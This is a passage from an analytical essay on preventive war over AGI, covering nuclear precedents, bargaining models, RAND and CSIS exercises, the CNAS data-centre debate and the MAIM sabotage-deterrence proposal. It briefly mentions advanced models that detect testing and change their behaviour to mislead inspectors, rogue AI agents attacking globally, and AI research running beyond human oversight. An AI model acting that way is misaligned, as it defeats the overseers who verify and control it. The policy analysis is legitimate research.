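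The claim that the likely consequences of an attack did not deter governments is hard to reconcile with what they said at the time. Indian officials feared that "the international community would condemn us" if they bombed Pakistan, and American officials thought the consequences of attacking China or North Korea would be too severe. Possibly a sense of threat determines whether a government considers an attack, and the likely consequences determine whether it goes ahead. An analysis that counts attacks seriously considered together with attacks carried out would then mostly show the effect of threat. If so, the statistical results are a good guide to which rivals will plan an attack, but a poorer guide to which will carry one out.

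Most of the attacks also took place during wars that had started for other reasons. Fuhrmann describes only two in the survey, Israel's raids of 1981 and 2007, as bolts from the blue.

### Declining powers and Japan's decision in 1941

The political scientist Dale Copeland argues more broadly in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that major wars usually start when a great power expects to decline deeply and irreversibly, and attacks while it is still strong. If there are several great powers, the attacker has to be clearly the strongest, because it may end up fighting all the others, but even the weaker may take the risk when there are only two. His main examples are Germany's decisions for war in 1914 and 1939.

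Copeland's theory can accommodate an apparent counterexample, the American decision not to fight the Soviet Union in the early 1950s, since the United States expected to lose its safety from attack but not its place as a leading power. But the theory is hard to test if we judge how deep an expected decline was only after seeing whether the country went to war.

Japan in 1941 was much weaker than the country it attacked. After Japan moved troops into southern Indochina that July, the United States froze Japanese assets and cut off Japan's oil. Japan got most of its oil from America and had less than two years' supply in reserve. The United States was also building ships so quickly that Japanese naval planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70 per cent of the American fleet's strength in 1941 to about 30 per cent in 1944. Japan could have regained its oil supply by giving up much of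 its empire in China. Its leaders decided instead to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies and to cripple the American fleet at Pearl Harbor so that it could not interfere. Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, compared Japan to a patient who would slowly die without a dangerous operation.

The simple version of Fearon's model shows how such a choice can make sense to a weak state. Suppose a state has a 20 per cent chance of winning (p is 0.2), the discount factor δ is 0.9, and the losses from war, c, are 0.5. It will attack if it expects its chance of winning to fall below about 11 per cent. But if c is 1 or more, a war now is worth at most 1 to it (2 minus c). Its rival can match that by conceding the benefit for a single period, so the weak state will never attack, however steep its decline. Even a desperate weak state will therefore fight only if it expects its losses to be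 fairly small. Japan's leaders hoped that early victories would persuade the Americans to accept a settlement, but the war ended with Japan's cities in ruins and the country under occupation.

An attempt to slow a rival can give that rival a reason to attack. American controls on AI chips loosely resemble the 1941 oil embargo on Japan, but they are much milder. China's economy and armed forces can function without the best AI chips, whereas Japan's navy would have had to stop sailing without oil. If China were cut off from all chips, or lost access to Taiwan's plants, its situation would be closer to Japan's, though it would not face as immediate a deadline.

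### Differences between the bomb and AGI

Most countries whose nuclear programmes were attacked were much weaker than the attacker, and none whose facilities were hit had nuclear weapons. Iraq's 1991 missile attack on Israel's Dimona plant is a partial exception, but the missiles missed by a wide margin and Iraq was already losing a war. The closest precedents for a great power deciding whether to strike another that already had nuclear weapons are the American debate after 1949 and the Soviet threats of 1969. Neither led to an attack, but two cases are weak evidence that such attacks are unlikely. If each had carried a 30 per cent chance of attack, there would still have been a 49 per cent chance that neither led to one.

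The governments in those two cases also had less to fear than a state facing a rival's AGI would, if the AGI argument is right. A growing Soviet arsenal would make American cities vulnerable, but it would not let Moscow dictate terms to Washington. China's bomb posed even less danger to the Soviet Union. Robert Johnson's 1964 case for restraint depended on the United States remaining far stronger than China. An adviser who thought a rival's AGI would cancel his own country's nuclear deterrent could not make that case. No government in the nuclear record had to decide whether to attack a rival when it expected to lose its own secure second strike, so the record may understate how strong the motive to attack could become.

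It is easier to judge when to attack a nuclear programme than when to attack an AI project. Israel wanted to hit Osirak before the reactor started up, because bombing it later could have spread radioactive material, and it bombed the Syrian reactor before that began operating too. A nuclear test is also unmistakable, even if the CIA was poor at predicting one. An AI project has no comparable moment after which bombing becomes more dangerous to bystanders. Bombing does achieve less once the developers have trained the model and copied it elsewhere, but a rival may not know that this has happened. The uranium that inspectors lost track of in Iran poses a milder version of this problem, because a country can hide 440 kilograms of uranium but cannot copy it.

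Civilian status did not protect nuclear sites from attack. France had supplied Osirak for peaceful purposes, and the reactor was under international safeguards. Iraq bombed the Bushehr plant, which was meant to generate electricity, as part of a wider campaign against Iran's economy. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions had even given nuclear power stations special protection. Private companies build most advanced AI and sell it to civilians, which might make an attack harder to justify, but data centres have only the general protection that the laws of war give to civilian property. They lose it if they make an effective contribution to military action and destroying them would bring a definite military advantage. That would be hard to judge if a company sold the same model to hospitals and to the armed forces.

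The number of vital sites is a more practical obstacle. Fuhrmann listed six Iranian facilities that an attacker would probably have had to destroy to set the programme back significantly, and thought this made success much less likely than against Iraq or Syria. A leading AI company may use more sites than that, and its competitors have others. The attacker would have to find a bottleneck, as the Allies tried to do in the Second World War when they attacked a Norwegian plant because they thought Germany's programme depended on its heavy water. A British commando raid on the plant failed in 1942, and hundreds of bombs dropped in November 1943 set back production by only a few months. In 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying the remaining heavy water to Germany. The closest equivalent for AI is the factories that make advanced chips, but the most important of these are in Taiwan, and most belong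 to neither of the two rivals.

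## What leaders would believe and how likely they are to attack

No government can measure what AGI will do before it arrives, so a decision to attack would rest on forecasts. In his chapter of the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller argues that the speed of progress towards AGI, and even its real effects, matter less to stability than what leaders believe about them. He separates two steps on the way to war. First, AI has to give leaders a motive to attack. Then deterrence has to fail, meaning that they decide attacking is a good idea despite the risks. Most writers on AI concentrate on the first step, but a frightened leader may still choose to do nothing, so Mueller concentrates on the second.

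Leaders might also attack for reasons other than fear. Mueller's list of motives includes hubris, confusion and a belief in one's own invincibility. A country with AGI might attack because it wrongly trusted its new missile defences, and a rival that saw this confidence growing might attack first, without waiting to find out whether it was justified.

### How much a belief can change

In the earlier formula for limited sabotage, the decision depends strongly on what leaders believe. A state attacks if sL > k + eC, where s is the chance that the sabotage works, L the loss it would avert, k its direct cost, e the chance of escalation and C the cost of war. Suppose a leader thinks the country would lose everything (a loss of 10) to the rival's AGI with probability q, and nothing otherwise, so that L is 10q. The results below use the same values as before for s (0.3), k (0.1) and C (50).

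| Believed chance that AGI would be decisive | Highest tolerable chance of escalation |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 5.2% |

Informed people disagree by this much. Delaney put the chance at more than even, and the commenter on his essay put it below 10 per cent. If the chance of escalation were 2 per cent, an adviser who shared Delaney's view would favour sabotage and one who shared the commenter's would oppose it, even if they agreed about everything else, including the condition of the rival's project.

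### What Washington came to believe

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how three ideas became popular in American policy circles after ChatGPT's release in 2022: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. Some senior Biden administration officials grew more concerned about AGI, and American policy came to centre on slowing China by limiting its access to chips.

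This history counts against a simple reading of the fifth premise. Officials who took the possibility of a decisive advantage seriously chose export controls, which are much less dangerous than an attack. But they were ahead at the time and had a low-risk way to stay there. A government that held the same beliefs but was behind and could not slow its rival this way would have fewer choices.

Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military and coercive potential to a rival that is already insecure. He doubts that the American government could do much to moderate expectations, because AI companies have strong reasons to raise them to attract investment. President Trump has instead declared that whoever wins AI wins. Chinese officials may dismiss a forecast from a company as salesmanship, but they would find it harder to ignore one from a president.

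In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that an all-out race, driven by the expectation that the winner will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, poses serious national security risks for the United States.

### Kreps and Brundage on speed

Kreps bases her case for a faster race on the security dilemma, in which one state's attempt to protect itself makes others feel less safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis showed that the dilemma is more severe when states cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones, because they assume the worst. Kreps points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union understood each other poorly and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks AI makes the problem worse because rivals can see so little of each other's progress.

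She therefore wants the period before AGI to be short and fairly open. Governments would not have to publish their models, but rivals should be able to follow test results and how much computing power is in use, perhaps by auditing hardware or monitoring how much electricity data centres use. She also expects AGI itself to help, because a government could use it to simulate how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade. If several governments ran their simulations on similar assumptions, they might be less likely to misread each other in a crisis.

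In the same collection, Mueller doubts that AI would be much good at this. He thinks decisions to go to war would be among the hardest things for AGI to predict, because many factors affect them and there are few past cases to learn from. Kreps herself concedes that a faulty simulation could mislead leaders who trusted it too much. She also concedes that openness creates a prisoner's dilemma, since a country that revealed its progress while its rival hid its own might fall behind.

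Brundage expects AI to advance much faster than Kreps does, and he sees the pace itself as the danger. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since then has been closer to his forecast. He notes that companies used to hold back some new models for many months, but by 2025 outside testers often had only days or weeks to test them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also each said that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did.

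Brundage fears that the same haste would affect governments. The Cold War became fairly stable only after the two sides had spent years working out ideas such as mutually assured destruction, investing in diplomacy and building contacts between their armed forces. AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. A government that thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might feel compelled to strike, even on incomplete information. Brundage calls this pre-emptive war, though it would be preventive as defined here unless the rival was about to attack. He also describes a "flash war", in which automated systems respond to each other too quickly for anyone to intervene. Mueller, by contrast, thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident.

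The balance between these arguments depends partly on how much a faster race would raise the annual risk of attack. Suppose a slow approach to AGI takes 20 years, with a 2 per cent chance of a preventive attack each year. The chance of at least one attack is then 33 per cent. A fast approach that took three years would be safer as long as the annual chance stayed below about 13 per cent. So Kreps could be right even if speed made each year several times as dangerous. But in the bargaining model, a sudden shift in power is more dangerous than a gradual one, and openness does not make the leader's promises credible.

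The danger of attack would be greatest if AGI led to superintelligence at an intermediate speed. IAPS argues that if the transition took months or years, China would probably notice American progress and be able to respond. If it were faster, China might be taken by surprise and have no time to attack, and if it were slower, the United States might never gain a decisive advantage. IAPS allows that a breakthrough in algorithms could cause a sudden jump, but thinks this would be surprising given how steady progress has been.

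The third premise therefore looks plausible, although a rival that noticed a shift might still misjudge how far along it was. Stokes, in the CNAS report, describes four phases of the competition: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it alone, and both have it. He warns that the phases may blur together. China might think the United States was on the cusp when it already had AGI, and attack too late. It might also overestimate American progress and attack a project that was years from success.

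### What Beijing expects

Stokes considers four interpretations of how far China is pursuing AGI and concludes that the country's approach is a messy, still-developing mix of all four. This makes it difficult to attribute a single belief to Beijing. Some Chinese companies and researchers may be aiming for AGI while officials care more about using AI in factories.

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* distinguishes four kinds of competition. A simple race has a finish line and one winner. An arms race relies on secrecy and on denying technology to the other side. An innovation race has many rounds and many winners. In a platform race, which has no end, countries compete to get people to adopt their technology. The paper argues that the United States is investing heavily in the simple race and the arms race, while China is increasingly competing in the innovation and platform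 races. A Chinese leader who saw the contest as an innovation or platform race would have little reason to bomb an American laboratory for reaching a benchmark first, especially since the lead on benchmarks changes often.

China's actions are only indirect evidence of what its leaders believe. A country that cannot buy the best chips has good reason to concentrate on applications, even if its leaders privately fear that AGI will be decisive.

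If China prefers to be a fast follower, as Mueller suggests it may, an attack would damage the research it hoped to steal. Its leaders might also doubt that Washington could effectively control and use AGI that a private company had built. The first reason for restraint lasts only as long as copying remains possible. Brundage writes that the leading companies are far from ready to stop sophisticated state attackers from stealing their technology. Security good enough to stop them would protect the American lead but also deprive China of a peaceful alternative to sabotage. An intelligence explosion could have a similar effect by widening the gap faster than spies could close it.

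Two speeches Xi gave in 2026 leave unclear whether he expects an American AGI to subordinate China. In July, he presented China as the leader of a new global AI order. *Red Kraken*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, interprets this as a declaration that China means to "dominate the United States in the AI race". At the APEC summit in November, he spoke of AI mainly as a source of economic growth. Even if he did expect an American AGI to subordinate China, he might see no advantage in announcing it.

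There is thus no strong evidence that Beijing now expects to be subordinated, but its view could change quickly. Mueller points out that both countries will have new leaders in the foreseeable future, probably before AGI arrives. A striking demonstration of American AI could also persuade officials who had ignored years of forecasts.

### Why a monopoly may be more dangerous than a race

Burdette and Demelash find that war is unlikely, but more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. They base this on a framework they developed of variables that affect the risk of preventive war, and on three scenarios of how pressure to attack could lead to war.

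The low overall probability fits Mueller's view of deterrence. Many states have hated each other, but wars between them have been rare, particularly since 1945. A war between great powers should be the easiest kind to deter because the losses would so clearly be high. Mueller sees no obvious reason why deterrence would work less well in disputes over AI, unless leaders come to believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous. This is a large exception, since the argument for preventive war assumes that they will believe it.

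Mueller and Burdette had already considered other ways AI might lead to war in "Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't", a July 2025 article written with their RAND colleagues Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak. Each route still requires leaders to decide to fight, so the existence of several routes does not make war likely. But low probabilities for each route could add up. If six independent routes each had a 2 per cent chance of leading to war, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 11 per cent.

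Several reasons could explain why a monopoly on AGI would be more dangerous than the race before it. The country with AGI would start from a stronger position and would know what AGI could do, whereas a country that feared a rival's AGI would be relying on predictions. The country with AGI could also use it to find its rival's data centres and break into their software, and the rival would have no AGI to defend them.

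However, the monopolist would have less to lose, because a rival that caught up would usually become its equal rather than dominate it. The sabotage formula can include all of these differences. Suppose a country is behind, thinks the chance of a decisive advantage is 50 per cent, would lose 10 and has a 30 per cent chance of successful sabotage. It would tolerate a 2.8 per cent chance of escalation. A monopolist might be 90 per cent sure of AGI's importance and have a 60 per cent chance of success, but lose only 5. It would tolerate a 5.2 per cent chance. These numbers are invented, but they show that greater confidence and a better chance of success can outweigh a smaller loss.

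There are also reasons to expect restraint. Instead of attacking, a monopolist could try to stay ahead by denying chips to its rival or by spending more. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. If China were only months behind, an American monopoly might end before officials had agreed on what to do with it. An attack might also be self-defeating if it persuaded other countries that the monopolist was as dangerous as they had feared.

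Nevertheless, if Burdette and Demelash are right and the United States builds AGI first, it would be more likely to attack a Chinese project that was catching up than China would be to attack the American one. Most discussion of the race assumes instead that China would attack to avoid falling behind. Chinese leaders who foresaw an American attack would have reason to hide or disperse their work, and the resulting suspicion could itself provoke one.

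### What exercises show

RAND has used role-play to study how American officials might react to AGI. Its "Day After AGI" exercises simulate a meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president. Someone playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion, and the participants recommend a course of action.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In its first stage, American intelligence agencies say the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the next, a leading American company says its system has crossed a threshold it considers AGI, and asks the government for direct support. Participants therefore had to judge a technical claim about a foreign programme and another from a company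 with an interest in the answer.

The participants' views about the advantage of being first affected how seriously they considered options that could help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who expected a large advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would require the government to bypass its usual procedures. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about AI's threat to humanity favoured slowing Chinese progress or speeding up American work. Those more concerned about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

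This supports but does not prove Mueller's claim that beliefs drive decisions. Some participants may have distrusted China from the start, which could have shaped both their view of AGI and their preferred response. A direct test of belief's effect would give otherwise similar groups different assessments of AGI and compare their decisions.

Six runs are also far too few to estimate how often a government would attack. If each group had a 20 per cent chance of choosing to attack, there would still be a 26 per cent chance that none of the six did. The exercises are more useful for showing what officials would want to know. Participants in Two Moonshots wanted the government to be able to quickly assess whether AGI gave its first owner a lasting advantage. Without that assessment, the people with the strongest prior opinions might dominate the meeting.

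Robot Insurgency, another scenario in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, begins with a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. In a tense race, a government could mistake an AI accident for sabotage and retaliate against a country that had done nothing. Conversely, a covert saboteur may escape blame at first, but the victim could discover the truth after both sides had already become more hostile.

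In July 2026, CSIS ran an exercise in which members of two House committees, from both parties, played Washington and an AI agent called Red Kraken played Beijing. The scenario began in the summer of 2027. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Such an agent might reproduce familiar Chinese tactics, but past operations contain no example of how Beijing behaves when it believes it is about to lose its power permanently.

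None of these exercises can recreate the fear of a real nuclear war. Participants may be bolder than they would be in office, because a strike they recommend has no real consequences. They could equally be more complacent, because they don't face the loss of their country's independence.

### The dispute over striking Chinese data centres

The possibility of an American attack received wide attention after CNAS published Stokes's report on 27 August 2026. Stokes worked on national security in the Obama administration and is now deputy director of the think tank's Indo-Pacific Security Program. He stipulated a world in which AGI exists or is imminent so that he could examine the consequences. He did not predict when AGI would come or assume that it is inevitable, although Wilkins wrote that the report makes that assumption.

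He considered the possibility that China might make a surprise breakthrough, even though the United States was months ahead. He wanted the government to assess whether it could stop China from getting AGI first by diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks or physical force. He thought it should consider, among other options, strikes on the data centres that trained and ran a Chinese AGI, including preventive strikes before China had finished building it. The report's formal recommendation was to rehearse an intervention in a scenario exercise.

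Stokes wrote that bombing would cross "a major threshold" in relations between the two countries, and that planners would have to consider the risk of a general war. According to a French account, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, he called strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. At an online event on 3 September, the South China Morning Post reported, he said that the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and others should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions.

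The headline on The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) was fair, since Stokes did urge the government to consider them. Others went further:

- Collins (2026), in *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, had a headline that presented bombing as Stokes's advice.
- OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, described the strikes as a proposal.
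- The Chinese news site Guancha also said that the think tank had proposed an attack, in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), whose title begins with the words "Reckless in the extreme".

Stokes proposed planning for strikes, not carrying them out. He no longer works for the government, and his report is not American policy. CNAS (2026) introduced the report the day before the event as a study of how AGI would affect competition between the two countries.

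The correction does not fully answer the criticism. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, told the South China Morning Post that strikes could start a war between two nuclear powers. He called it "the height of recklessness" to bomb data centres because of how China might use them in future. This objection applies most strongly to a strike before China had AGI, when nobody could know whether the project would succeed or what Beijing would do with AGI. Guancha similarly said the idea used a technology that does not yet exist to justify action against civilian infrastructure, and would push technological competition towards open war.

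Planning in advance gives officials time to work through the likely consequences of a strike, and they might then reject it, as their predecessors did when they considered attacking China's nuclear programme in 1964. Without preparation, a president might have to decide within days on the basis of an alarming intelligence report. But public discussion of the plans may convince Chinese officials that an attack is likely, particularly if they learn about it from headlines that present a contingency plan as a proposal.

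Stokes, a former American official, thinks it prudent to examine strikes the United States might make on a rival if it became the "laggard state". China is the laggard for now, so Chinese planners may think it prudent to examine strikes on the United States.

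## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Stokes wanted American officials to prepare for a possible Chinese breakthrough. A more ambitious idea is for both countries to make the threat of sabotage known in advance, so that neither tries for a decisive lead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang co-founded the AI company Scale AI. The proposal relies on the same fear that could lead to preventive war. If a government knows that rivals are likely to attack any project that threatens to subordinate them, it has less reason to start one.

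### The proposal

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if one state races to superintelligence, its rivals have reason to stop the project. A state that succeeds and keeps control of the system may be able to dominate every other state. If it loses control, the AI may endanger everyone, including countries that took no part in the race. A promise of good behaviour would not reassure rivals, because even a well-meaning government could lose control of its AI.

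Proponents of deterrence by sabotage most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research and development that runs without people. This fully automated form of an intelligence explosion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one, and it would happen when human oversight was weakest. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to their critics, that even the allies of a state that tried this would have good reason to worry.

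Rivals would respond in steps. They would start by spying on the project and might then secretly degrade its training runs. If that failed, they could openly attack its data centres, first with cyberattacks and then, as a last resort, with missiles. In dire circumstances they might threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the racing state a chance to back down before the next.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend several measures to keep this from turning into a war:

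- Governments should tell each other which AI projects they would not tolerate and how they would respond, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a larger one.
- They should build large data centres far from cities, where a strike would kill fewer people.
- They should open their projects to inspection, perhaps by AI systems that would examine a rival's code and report only whether it complied with an agreement.
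- They should not bury or fortify their projects in ways that a rival would see as preparation for a bid for dominance.

Each state would therefore leave its own AI projects open to attack. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar vulnerability in 1972, when they signed a treaty limiting their missile defences.

States could still compete in ordinary ways. *Superintelligence Strategy* also urges them to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and to build up their own chip industries. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the standoff would hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until states could move to an arrangement they could verify. If humanity then chose to attempt a recursion, it could do so under controlled conditions after long preparation.

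### A prediction and a recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues predict that states will sabotage threatening AI projects, so that something like MAIM is already the default. They also recommend that states make this arrangement clearer and more stable, but they do not advocate attacking anyone now. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney found it unclear whether the MAIM paper was meant as a prediction or a recommendation. A defender of the MAIM paper agreed in a comment that it could have been clearer. This person took the prediction to be that states can cripple large AI projects and have reason to do so, and the advice to be that states should preserve that vulnerability even if AI comes to depend less on huge data centres.

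Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier projects have lax security, a fragile supply of chips, and data centres that are hard to bury because they give off so much heat. They also argue that intelligence agencies and military hackers need little prompting to prepare for sabotage, because such work is their job even when the stakes are low.

Such preparations may well exist, but a secret threat deters nobody. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis asks why states have done nothing beyond export controls to stop each other's AI progress if they already have reason to sabotage it. Michael Mazarr of RAND wrote in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, in early 2026, that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to be thinking in these terms. The American government has since continued to declare that it intends to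 dominate AI, and has shown no sign that it expects anyone to sabotage its companies in response.

MAIM is therefore a weak description of the present. It identifies a motive that could become strong but does not yet restrain anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that ideas about what is normal can change quickly, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. That is a good reason to take the recommendation seriously, but it also means that the regime does not exist yet and governments would have to build it.

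### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), two nuclear powers each have a secure second strike, so neither can gain by attacking. MAIM differs from MAD on most points, although Hendrycks and colleagues say it would resemble it.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a state threatens to destroy | Its attacker's cities | Its rival's AI project, and more if the conflict grows |
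| When it would act | After a nuclear attack | Before the rival finishes its AI |
| What it would react to | Missiles, which radar and satellites can detect | Its own judgement of a foreign research project |
| How certain the effect is | Almost certain | Uncertain, and possibly only a delay |
| Whether striking first pays | No, because the victim can still retaliate | Perhaps, if the sabotage works and the victim does not escalate |

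Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make MAD work. A nuclear attack is an unmistakable trigger for retaliation, the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it, and the victim's own weapons will survive and reach their targets. Nuclear weapons also do not launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this. Wildeford and Delaney think MAIM clearly lacks four of these conditions (the trigger, visibility, attribution and shared understanding) and may lack the other three.

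Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it is a mistake to judge MAIM by the standards of MAD. MAD deters by threatening retaliation, whereas under MAIM a state would disrupt a project before it became dangerous. The state would not need an arsenal that could survive an attack, and the risk of sabotage could discourage a developer even if the developer never learned who was responsible.

They are right about retaliation but only half right about attribution, because the steps from spying to missiles are also supposed to warn a developer that a rival wants the work to stop. A developer who blames a ruined training run on faulty equipment will repair the equipment and start again without getting the warning.

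Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is apt, but it does not suggest that repeated sabotage leads to stability, because another war followed within a year of the American bombing in 2025.

More fundamentally, Mazarr objects that nuclear peace rested on the knowledge that a first strike would be futile, whereas MAIM makes a first strike the normal way to enforce the rules. In an earlier essay, he, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also pointed out that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival acted could then prevent the attack, which would give the leader reason to hurry and the rival reason to strike early.

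The comparison with MAD fails on this point, and the commenter who defended the paper conceded that MAIM would be less stable. But Hendrycks and Khoja call the comparison a teaching device, and the proposal could be sound without it. That depends on whether states could agree on what is forbidden, detect violations, and make the threat frightening enough to deter them.

### Red lines

Drawing on earlier research on deterrence, MIRI sets out seven conditions for a threat to work:

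1. A state cannot do the forbidden thing without crossing the red line.
2. Its rival can monitor the line.
3. The rival can explain clearly where it is.
4. The rival is able to carry out its threat.
5. The rival is willing to do so.
6. The threatened cost is greater than what the state would gain.
7. The state's leaders take costs and benefits into account.

Abecassis thinks MAIM has the most trouble with the first three. AI research is gradually becoming automated, so a developer can approach a recursion in steps that are each too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. A government also cannot easily draw the line at a particular skill. A company that trains a model to write better software will probably also make it better at AI research, and developers can extend a model's abilities after training in ways they did not foresee.

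Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion is a usable red line, at least in the extreme case where a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation on their own. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have suggested they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Courts likewise enforce laws that require people to act "reasonably". IAPS gives the example of Russian jets near NATO countries. Nobody has said exactly what a jet would have to do before NATO shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew NATO would never fire.

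In these examples, however, both sides would recognise a serious violation once it had happened, because a blackout or an intruding aircraft is a public event. A laboratory would move from mostly to fully automated research out of public view. AI engineers already rely on coding agents, and no government has treated this as a provocation. Vague red lines could thus deter a blatant recursion but not the gradual steps towards it. MIRI adds that the recursion itself is the latest point at which a line could be drawn, and that drawing it there leaves almost no room for error.

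### Hidden or sudden progress

A rival also has to notice that someone has crossed the line. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold notes that the easiest things to watch are chips, computing power and data centres. New algorithms, new model designs and better ways of learning from data may matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had developed for much less than American companies spent on theirs. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them.

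Arnold describes two mistakes a government could make. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and sabotage a harmless project. Or they might overlook a powerful new kind of model and let China win unopposed. The second mistake looks far worse to a government that fears permanent domination, so it may attack on doubtful evidence. The other side can foresee this and might attack first to protect its own project.

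Closer observation could be mistaken for theft, because a spy who can watch a project can usually steal from it too. It would also be difficult, since at least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models, some at several sites, and each side may spread false information to appear less advanced than it is. Even an inspector with full access could be misled, because advanced models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour, according to Rendall and colleagues.

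Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that MAIM at least offers a remedy, because states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a government cannot credibly threaten to punish something it cannot see until the inspections begin. The government could instead threaten targets it can see, such as ordinary data centres or assets unrelated to AI, but its rival would regard that as blackmail.

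While security at the laboratories stays poor, a government could learn a good deal by spying and use what it found to press for inspections. But MAIM could make progress harder to detect. A company or government that expects progress to provoke sabotage has more reason to hide it than one whose rivals only want to catch up.

Commentators also disagree about how fast a recursion would be. Abecassis reports that some people think it could be too quick for anyone to identify and respond to, and Arnold recalls that Bostrom considered a transition taking minutes, hours or days. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years, which would give rivals plenty of time to respond. If it took only days, MAIM would fail no matter how well states had designed it.

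Mazarr makes the opposite objection. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields, with many of the benefits taking years to arrive. No single moment would then offer a chance of absolute dominance, so MAIM would address a danger that was unlikely to arise. Hendrycks and Khoja had argued a few months earlier that governments cannot base their security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about automated research. This answers Mazarr only in part, because although a government might reasonably guard against a sudden breakthrough, it should not do so with threats that make war more likely if progress turns out to be gradual. MAIM is therefore most useful if AI advances at an intermediate speed, which is also when the danger of attack is greatest.

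### Whether the threat would be strong enough

Most of the evidence on Amazon's data centres, chip supplies and nuclear programmes suggests that an attack on an AI project would only delay it. Mazarr adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. MIRI doubts that delay is enough to deter a state that hopes to dominate the world or fears that a rival will. Abecassis has taken part in war games in which the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects in secret. Both projects slowed down, but he had yet to see sabotage stop one. This outcome looks plausible, though it comes from only a few games, and the players showed less restraint than MAIM is supposed to produce.

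MIRI distinguishes between threats of denial, which would make the forbidden project fail, and threats of punishment, which would make the other side regret the project even if it succeeded. Denial is usually safer. If sabotage cannot reliably stop a project, MAIM must depend on punishment and the risk of war.

That risk has to be high enough to deter one side but low enough for the other to accept, which the earlier formula for sabotage can show with a small addition. The rival carries out its threat only if sL > k + eC, where s is the chance that sabotage works, L the loss it would avert, k its direct cost, e the chance of escalation and C the cost of war. Let G be what the racing state expects to gain if nobody stops it, and D what it loses if sabotage ruins the project. It holds back only if

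(1−s)G < sD + eC

Deterrence works only if both conditions are true. A larger e makes racing less attractive, but it also makes the rival less willing to act. In the table, k is still 0.1 and C is still 50, with L at 10 and D at 1.

| Chance that sabotage works | Expected gain from racing | The racing state holds back if the chance of war is above | The rival carries out its threat if the chance of war is below | Can the threat work? |
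|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 13.4% | 5.8% | No |
| 40% | 10 | 11.2% | 7.8% | No |
| 60% | 10 | 6.8% | 11.8% | Yes |
| 40% | 6 | 6.4% | 7.8% | Yes |

When each side has 10 at stake, the threat can work only if sabotage has about an even chance of stopping the project, which is hard to achieve if most attacks only delay it. A government that takes loss of control seriously is easier to deter, which is why the dilemma at the start of the argument matters. The last row assumes that the racing state sees a 20 per cent chance of losing control of its AI and counts that outcome as a loss of 10, so its expected gain falls from 10 to 6. The rival still loses 10, because it suffers whether or not the racing state keeps control.

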